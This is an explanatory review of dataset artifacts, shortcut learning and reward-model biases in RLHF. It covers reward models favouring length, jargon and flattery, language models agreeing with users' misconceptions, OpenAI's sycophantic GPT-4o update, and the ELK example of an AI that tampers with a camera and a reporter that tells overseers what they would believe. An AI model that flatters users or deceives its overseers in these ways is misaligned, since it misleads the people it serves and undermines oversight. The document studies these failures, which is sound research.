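A larger dataset also makes recognising sources more worthwhile. Suppose a rule for detecting the first source takes 5,000 bits to state and saves an extra 0.048 bits per label. It shortens the total code after about 103,000 labels, and web collections contain billions of items. However, recognition limits the harm, because a model that uses the tag only on pictures resembling the first source will make fewer mistakes elsewhere than one that uses it everywhere.

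### Variety and size

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. On the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated this difference in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the researchers measured "effective robustness", which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test minus the accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same score on ordinary ImageNet.

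Earlier studies found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out the number of pictures as the cause of CLIP's robustness. To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. A CLIP model trained on these pictures and their text was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same pictures with ordinary labels.

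Fang and colleagues then trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures from a collection called YFCC, using the pictures alone. For the final stage of training, a program made rough labels by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories. This network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9 and 19.9 per cent of a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The wording of the prompts and CLIP's training objective also made little difference. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution.

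This supports part of the hopeful argument, since changing the mix of pictures helped and adding more of the same did not. But the experiments compared whole collections, which differ in more than diversity. The tests were also variations on ImageNet, so they could miss artifacts specific to web data.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal to find such artifacts. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they chose one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and another on which it did badly. The model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but only 70.9 per cent of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8 per cent against the sky to 41.8 per cent in trees.

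Other models had similar problems. In the table, ViT-L/14 is a larger network than ViT-B/16, and LAION-2B has about five times as many pictures as LAION-400M. DataComp-1B has about half as many pictures as LAION-2B, but its makers filtered them more strictly.

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
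| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Larger networks and stricter filtering helped more than adding images. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds using a model trained on LAION-400M, which should exaggerate the drop for other models trained on that collection. Even so, switching to LAION-2B reduced the drop by less than two points.

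The comparison with ImageNet models is less fair, because the hard backgrounds were ones a CLIP model had done badly on, and the ImageNet models had trained on labelled pictures of the same animals. In the last two rows, models that did equally well on the easy backgrounds differed only slightly on the hard ones.

Backgrounds probably do not explain the whole drop either. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) masked the background when testing CLIP models, and for two of the strongest, gaps of around 10 and 6 points remained almost unchanged. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the problem to differences in viewpoint, differences in the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species. For instance, a polar bear on grass may also be further from the camera than one on snow.

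### Recognising the source

Given the ten-source calculation, it matters whether models can tell where an item came from. Networks are much better at this than people. Liu and He's network scored 84.7 per cent at naming which of three large image collections a picture came from. They gave the same task to twenty machine-learning researchers, who averaged 45.4 per cent with as many labelled examples as they liked.

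Networks can also pick up this information without training on source labels. Liu and He took a model trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures, and not on any of the three collections. They then trained only a simple linear classifier on the model's numerical summaries of images, and it identified the correct source 76.2 per cent of the time.

Much of what reveals a picture's source may have little to do with what the picture shows. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the three collections differ in their typical picture size. Researchers usually resize pictures before training, which leaves faint traces of the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to identify which collection a picture came from, then gave them 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 by 100 pixels. That size is common in the DataComp collection,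 and the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to it. When the researchers blurred the traces by shrinking every picture and enlarging it again, accuracy on real pictures fell from about 85 to about 70 per cent.

They also used summaries of the pictures to group them by content, without the source labels. The groups matched the sources for only 47 per cent of the pictures, so they concluded that the collections differ little in content. But grouping picks out the most prominent differences, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss subtler ones. A linear classifier trained on the same summaries with source labels reached 67 per cent. Whether the sources differ in content or in some other way hardly matters for dilution, because a model can use any trace of the source to decide when to apply a shortcut.

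Text datasets carry similar traces. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) examines C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three datasets filtered from the same web archive, Common Crawl. A small language model correctly identified the source dataset for 74.8 per cent of texts. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the model was right 88 per cent of the time, while two researchers averaged 63 per cent.

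Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o mini rewrite the texts to find out which features let a classifier identify their source dataset. Accuracy at distinguishing C4 from FineWeb fell from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent when the rewrites only had to keep the length and content, and to 66.0 per cent when the instructions also discouraged lists and paragraph breaks. A classifier that used only word counts scored 63.5 per cent on the original texts. Formatting, vocabulary and subject matter all seem to contribute.

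Language models reproduce these traces in the text they generate. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three language models, each trained on a different collection. A classifier trained on the original collections identified the right one 89.2 per cent of the time. They also tested a model trained on a mixture of seven sources, including books, computer code and Wikipedia. The classifier assigned its output to the seven sources in roughly the proportions of the training mixture. The model had therefore learned to imitate each source instead of blending them into one average style. A model needs this ability to use source-specific shortcuts, but the experiment did not test whether the model used them.

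Pooling datasets still improves average performance. Liu and He trained a separate model on each of six image collections and another on an equal mixture of all six, using the same total number of images each time. The model trained on the mixture had the best average result across the six collections, but the model trained only on a given collection did best on that collection. Mansour and Heckel found the same pattern for text, and their model trained on the mixture also did best on two outside tests.

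### Artifacts that many sources share

Collections that are hard to tell apart can still be biased in the same way. Liu and He tested 20 combinations of three image collections, and the hardest to separate, with an accuracy of only 62.8 per cent, included both DataComp and LAION. Both consist of images taken from Common Crawl and filtered with CLIP. Using the same quality filter on two collections can distort both in the same way.

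Some artifacts are common across the web because many people make pictures in the same way. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) found that about half the pictures in LAION-2B contain writing and that about 30 per cent of the words in the captions also appear in the pictures. A model can therefore match many pictures with their captions just by reading the writing in them. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models were less vulnerable to spurious visual cues than simple classifiers were, and that larger versions did better, but that writing in the picture misled CLIP models much more.

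Cameras leave less visible traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million LAION pictures that still had camera metadata. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Photographers probably use longer lenses at matches because they stand far from the players, so adding pictures from more websites would not remove the pattern. It could mislead a model when a fan photographs a match with a phone.

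To test whether such correlations affect what models learn, Stojnić and colleagues first changed how ImageNet pictures were compressed. They assigned each category one of 22 settings of JPEG, the common photograph format, and varied the share of pictures that used the assigned setting. As the share rose, the networks did better on test pictures compressed the same way and worse on the original ones. The networks' summaries of pictures also contained more information about other technical details, such as the make of the camera.

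The researchers then selected three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures in which topics and camera settings were strongly, moderately or weakly associated. The moderate set was a random sample, so it had LAION's natural level of association. They trained a network on each set and tested whether, given a photograph, it could find another of the same thing taken with a different type of camera. Camera type interfered most with the network trained on the strong set, which was also the worst at recognising ordinary objects. The network trained on the weak set was the best at recognising objects, though this may be partly because that set had a more even mix of topics.

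Changing how a network is trained can reduce this dependence without requiring more pictures. When Stojnić and colleagues added blur, colour changes and conversion to grey during training, a network's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. Networks trained on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed identically, were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on photographs, apparently because the generator had learned to reproduce the traces.

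### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The most ambitious claim for scale is that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world. A model's representation of an input is the list of numbers the model computes for it, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models grow, their representations increasingly place the same items close to each other. The paper suggests that images and text are different views of one underlying reality, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and that better models of either will represent that reality in similar ways.

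This argument against artifacts is serious because it compares images with text. A name tag or a compression setting affects pictures but normally doesn't affect text, so an artifact of that kind cannot explain why a vision model agrees with a language model.

Part of the measured agreement may come from the measures themselves. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some scores rise with a model's size even when two representations are unrelated. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the similarities between all pairs of items. If the representations are pure noise, with d numbers for each of n items, the expected CKA is roughly

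d / (n + d)

For 1,000 items, this is about 0.09 when d is 100 and 0.5 when d is 1,000. Larger models usually have more numbers per item, which alone can make them seem more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Larger models have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck.

Other measures compare only neighbourhoods. They find each item's k nearest neighbours in both representations and count how many are the same. With n items, unrelated representations share a fraction k/(n − 1) of these neighbours on average, whatever the value of d. For ten neighbours among 1,000 items, that is about 1 per cent.

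To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that, for example, pictures no longer matched their captions. They repeated the search for the best pair of layers on each shuffle and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards greater global similarity largely disappeared, but larger models still matched each other more closely in which items were neighbours. The distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on neighbourhood relationships.

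The global version may still be true. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. In its tests of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, and trained models only 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. The high score for untrained models shows how much architecture can contribute, but not whether the rest of the similarity comes from statistics peculiar to the data or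 from facts about the world that the data record.

### A shared world or a shared sample

Even if large models do agree more, their agreement doesn't show that they have learned the right rule. If two laboratories trained quite different networks on the original 1,000 horse photographs and both networks learned the tag rule, they would agree on every picture, including the 100 that both got wrong. They would also agree on every photograph from other people, where the tag carries no information, although each would be right only half the time. They would agree just as completely if both had learned the shape of a horse perfectly.

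An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. Here, complete agreement is equally probable whether the networks learned about horses or about the sample, so it does not favor either explanation. If the laboratories had instead used collections with unrelated artifacts, two networks that relied on those artifacts would agree on about half of new pictures, and would have less than a one in a million chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. Such a run would be good evidence that both networks had learned something common to the two collections, though this could still be an artifact that both contain.

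Large models are closer to the first case, because their developers often draw on the same web archive. Images and text overlap less, but people choose what to photograph and what to write about for similar reasons. Photographs of polar bears usually show snow, and texts about polar bears often mention it. A vision model and a language model could both associate the bears closely with snow, and so agree with each other, while relying on snow too much to recognise a bear on grass. This link also exists in the Arctic, so the agreement does reflect the world, but it doesn't show that the link is as strong there as in what people record. Reporting bias can also produce agreement, when photographers and writers leave out the same ordinary things.

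Several philosophical replies make a related point. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models converge, but argues that the mathematics of Huh and colleagues identifies only how often things occur together in the process that generates the data. For web data, that process includes photographers, websites and filters as well as the things in the pictures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and warns that spurious correlations could be mistaken for genuine representation. The forum post *an ontology of representations limits of universality* questions whether preferring simple solutions leads networks to the truth. The tag rule is a counterexample, since it is simpler than the shape rule but doesn't hold outside the dataset.

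Learners with different experience could provide better evidence. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if larger and better models approach a representation of reality that brains share, they should also match brain activity more closely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, even between models and human brains, but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations converge to. People learn about horses and snow partly by seeing them directly, so a match between models and brains is harder to attribute to a web archive. The match is not fully independent evidence, because people also learn from photographs and text, and people produced the photographs and text used to train the models.

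## What do models learn about human values from raters?

Developers rarely have an exact definition of a good answer, so they collect people's judgements. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train a language model to write answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like the workers who wrote NLI sentences, raters have habits, which can create patterns in the ratings that have little to do with how good the answers are.

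### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The predicted chance that a rater will prefer one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the log loss on the raters' choices.

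Suppose raters respond to quality but also add 0.5 units for every extra 100 words. One answer is better by 1 unit, and the other is 300 words longer. The longer answer gains 1.5 units for length and loses 1 for quality, so raters prefer it with probability 0.62. A reward model that scored only quality would predict 0.27. Encoding 1,000 such choices would take 1,350 bits with the quality-only scores and 956 bits with the length term, compared with 1,000 bits without any model. The best fit includes the length term because length helps predict what these raters choose. As with the photographer's tag, more data from the same source would not remove this term.

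Training the language model can then magnify the preference for longer answers. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the longer one 62 per cent of the time when β is 1, 92 per cent when β is 5 and 99 per cent when β is 10.

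### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of length in three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. Stack used votes on technical answers from the website Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one worse. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
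|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Comparisons the reward model got right | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, the rule "choose the longer answer" barely helps predict raters' choices. It reduces the information needed to record them by less than 0.01 bits per choice, or about 184 bits across all 19,600 comparisons. Yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, and nearly all of the reward gained in training came from writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual comparisons during training and found that the reward model's confidence stayed low on most of them. Its confident predictions usually favored the longer answer,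 even when they were wrong. Length is easy to detect, and the other things that raters responded to were apparently harder to learn.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. The resulting language models beat their starting models in 56, 59 and 64 per cent of comparisons, against 58, 58 and 63 per cent with the learned rewards. The judges were language models, which may also favour long answers, but that bias cannot explain the whole result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48 and 52 per cent of comparisons. Training for length may have made the answers more descriptive, so length is partly a legitimate sign of quality.

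Balancing the data, so that longer answers won as often as shorter ones, had mixed results. On Stack, the language model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF and won 57 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF model. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6 per cent of the time. On RLCD, the balanced reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

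Ordinary ratings make it hard to separate a feature from whatever usually accompanies it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. To test jargon, for example, a language model rewrote an answer to add jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and asked three people to judge each pair.

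They compared these judgements with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of the pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

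The length term in the worked example came from the raters, but some of these errors seem to come from the reward models. In a sample of the Skywork data, an answer won 54.4 per cent of the time when it was the only one with jargon, and 65.5 per cent when it was the only one with a list. On the new pairs, the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences. However, the people who judged the new pairs had not produced the training data, so part of the gap may reflect differences between raters.

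### Agreement with the user

A language model is sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared, taken from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict which answer the rater chose. It predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

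The researchers then used 266 common misconceptions to test cases where agreeing with the user conflicts with telling the truth. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time. The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers also became less reliable on harder misconceptions. They had not stated the false beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so some of their errors probably came from ignorance rather than a wish for agreement.

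*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the ratings a smaller role. Across three preference datasets, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where it was appropriate to agree with the user.

Even a local bias can affect the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that light training increases agreement with a false claim if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters, this depends on the average of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correction. A majority for agreement is not enough. Suppose p is 0.6 for nine pairs in ten and 0.01 for the tenth. Raters then choose agreement 54 per cent of the time,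 but the average is

0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095

so the scores favour correction. To see how often real scores favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user had made a mistake. For 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring of several new answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

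*One Bias After Another* (2026) found sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, but much less in the four recent ones. It used only questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but the company did not report an experiment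 that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update. User trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measure the same approval that the new signal rewarded. They are unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoy, just as a held-out test from the same dataset is unlikely to expose a shortcut that works throughout that dataset.

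Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the person who wrote the message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings lead to more sycophancy than ratings from independent people, because someone with a mistaken belief is then the one rating the answer that corrects it.

### Corrections

Developers can try to teach a reward model to ignore a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained theirs on extra comparisons in which the losing answer contained added jargon, padding or another of the five features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon. It rose by about 4 percentage points for lists and flattery, because the original reward models had not favoured these features more than people did.

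Using a language model as the rater doesn't necessarily avoid sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to choices made by the language model Gemma, guided by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet sycophancy received a positive weight in the reward. Because the reward is built from named criteria, its developers could see this weight and change it. Adding a penalty for sycophancy reduced the influence of users' stated opinions.

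Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty while training a small language model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. Shorter answers may leave less room for expressing doubt.

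Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or makes the answers worse. The retrained model writes different answers from those in the collection, so developers need to measure several features in its new answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias. The same standard applies to methods that don't change the reward model's training, such as the one in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which targets five features of style.

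### Predicting the truth or predicting the rater

These corrections all depend on someone noticing a particular bias. A more general concern is that a model may learn what the rater will approve instead of what is good or true. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some plans would lose the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appeared to be there. To predict those pictures correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering internally.

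Developers could therefore train a second component, the reporter, to use the system's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the training labels. Christiano and colleagues describe two rules that the reporter might learn. A direct translator converts the system's information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the pictures and gives that as its answer.

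| What happened | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has obviously taken it | No | No | No |
| It is gone, but the camera shows it in place | Yes | No | Yes |

If 100 of 10,000 training questions are like the last row, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator misses 100. As with other labelling errors, the rule that reproduces the mistakes gives the shorter total code, unless that rule takes many more bits to state than the other.

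Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with such errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, use an AI critic to flag possible mistakes, and recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. They estimate that if training needs 10,000 labels, it can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The results on length and misconceptions suggest that ordinary ratings have far more systematic errors than that.

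Perfect labels may make it harder to train a reporter that directly translates the system's internal state, because a reporter that simulates a person's answers fits those labels equally well. The human simulator may be simpler if the system's internal description of the world is very different from a person's. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one possible remedy, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. But a human simulator could meet this requirement by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider.

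### Can ratings select a concept the model already has?

A more hopeful view is that models do not have to learn human values from scratch through ratings. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, notes that networks trained without labels often develop a simple internal signal for "tree". Wentworth calls trees a natural abstraction, meaning that the concept keeps the information about a tree that matters far away from it and omits details such as the position of each cell. Wentworth estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that systems trained for prediction will develop a similarly simple representation of human values. Training on ratings would then only need to select that representation, which could already predict the ratings well.

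For this to work, the ratings must be good enough to point towards human values but too poor to reveal how they were produced. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions, and gives the selection step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success even if the simple representation exists.

Code length helps to show when a model would stop favoring "what is good" over "what these raters approve". Suppose a pretrained network needs 1,000 more bits to specify the approval rule, but that rule saves 0.05 bits per rating by predicting the ratings better. After 20,000 ratings, the approval rule gives the shorter total code. Random errors in the ratings delay this point because they make both rules less informative, while collecting more ratings brings the dataset closer to it.

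In a comment on the essay, Chris Leong objects that a system good at prediction will also have concepts of what various groups of people say about values. If the ratings depend on what people say, one of these concepts will probably fit the ratings better than human values do. Wentworth agreed, and gave this as the reason alignment by default would most likely fail. Pretraining may make the problem worse. As Christiano and colleagues note, a system that predicts the world well already needs a good model of human behaviour, which a human simulator could reuse. The extra 1,000 bits in the example might then shrink to almost nothing.

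Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. The answers the model ranked highest were then consistently less sycophantic, so it contained information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully use. This partly supports both the idea that pretraining can supply a useful concept and the objection that ratings may fail to select it.

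### Considered judgement

The argument so far assumes that raters can be wrong about what is good. Some people think there is no truth about preferences beyond what a person would judge after careful thought. On this view, the length term in the worked example may not be an error, since the raters may like long answers.

A rater's quick choice can differ from the one they would make after more thought. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several possible aims for AI, including revealed preferences, which people show by their choices, and ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and well informed. A reward model learns from revealed preferences. To learn about ideal ones, developers would have to check, for example, whether raters still chose a longer answer after noticing that its extra 300 words repeated the rest. In its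 first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, which provides a rough test of whether people prefer the feature itself. In these pairs, people favoured lists more strongly than the training data had suggested, so they may really like lists. They favoured jargon less than in the training data, where it may have accompanied better content.

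On questions of fact, though, the right answer doesn't depend on what the user wants. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, users attributed famous poems to the wrong poets, such as a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, and the models often repeated the error.

People's considered judgements also depend on what they read and hear while forming them. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who sees an advertisement and, after much thought, comes to want a world full of paperclips. Beforehand, this person would not have cared which of many advertisements to watch, and would have thought a paperclip world was bad after watching almost any of the others. They propose giving more weight to the conclusion the person would reach in most of these cases, even if nobody can identify how the manipulation worked.

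The judgement people would reach in most possible cases can also mislead. If most changes to the air slowly damaged people's reasoning, the most common judgement across possible atmospheres would come from people with damaged reasoning. Christiano and colleagues would therefore make an exception for conditions close to those humans are adapted to.

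## Can dataset patterns be told from world patterns?

Every correction for reward models depends on someone deciding that a pattern in the ratings is a mistake. A program cannot make that decision from the data alone, as a new version of the horse example shows.

Imagine two worlds in which half of all photographs show a horse. In the first, horses lead to tags, because most stables print their name on pictures of their horses. Tags appear on 90 per cent of horse pictures and 10 per cent of others, and a company collects 1,000 pictures at random. In the second world, half of all pictures have a tag, whatever they show. The company looks through 2,000 of them and keeps each one with probability 0.9 if horse and tag are both present or both absent, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The average numbers are:

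| | Horse, tag | Horse, no tag | No horse, tag | No horse, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world, random sample | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Second world, before selection | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Second world, after selection | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |

Any given sequence of tagged and untagged pictures has the same probability in both collections. A program that examines such a collection and answers "first world" with probability v is therefore right with probability v in the first world and 1 − v in the second, so raising its accuracy in one world lowers it equally in the other. Adding more pictures doesn't help, and neither does examining the pixels if only horse and tag affected which pictures the company kept.

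Any dataset could be a fair sample of one world or a biased sample of many others. Let p(x) be the share of items of kind x in the dataset, and q(x) their share in some other world that contains every kind of item in the dataset. Sampling that world and keeping each item with probability proportional to p(x)/q(x) gives the same shares p(x).

Someone who finds the first world more plausible because it needs no selection rule is making an assumption about how people collect pictures. The collection itself cannot support that assumption, which would have been wrong about many datasets in which researchers later found artifacts.

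Information from outside the collection could settle the question. Someone who knew that the company had thrown away 1,000 pictures would suspect the second world. Someone could also intervene by asking randomly chosen photographers to take pictures of 20 horses. About 18 of the pictures would have tags in the first world and about 10 in the second. A second collection would also help if its makers had not selected pictures in the same way. Practical methods for finding and removing shortcuts also need something from outside the data, though it is sometimes easy to overlook.

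### Finding the cue

Partial-input baselines and relevance maps can reveal a cue, but they can't show how the data came about. If a network had learned the tag rule, its relevance map would highlight the tag in both worlds.

Lapuschkin and colleagues recognised the tag in their maps as a shortcut because they knew that text is not part of a horse. Prior knowledge is harder to apply to cues whose role nobody understands, such as a slight difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-rays.

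### Editing the examples

Contrast sets add interventions on the test data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset makers change ordinary test items slightly, usually so that the correct label changes while any artifacts stay. One item pairs photographs with the true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one image. The statement becomes false if "two" becomes "three" or "chow dogs" becomes "cats". A model that relied on the rest of the wording would label all three versions true. For the horse pictures, an editor could remove the horse and leave the tag.

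Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets. For many of them, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 items. Models did worse on these than on the original tests, by up to 25 per cent. They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. If a model gets 90 per cent of items right and its errors are independent, it will get every item in a set of five right only 59 per cent of the time, so low consistency does not by itself show that a model is using a shortcut.

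Contrast sets, which are made by editing test items, work only if the editor knows the correct label after each change. That is easy with photos of dogs and cats, but few people could edit a chest X-ray and say whether the result shows pneumonia. The editor also has to think of the right changes. As Gardner and colleagues point out, a contrast set can reveal that a model makes mistakes on variations of a test item, but it cannot confirm that the model handles them all correctly, because nobody can label every possible variation. Partial-input tests have the same limitation, since a baseline that fails may have missed an artifact that is present.

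Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. Their system works in stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system runs this code on the training data and keeps patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the data.
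3. It checks whether the classifier favours that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls clearly, the classifier was using the pattern.

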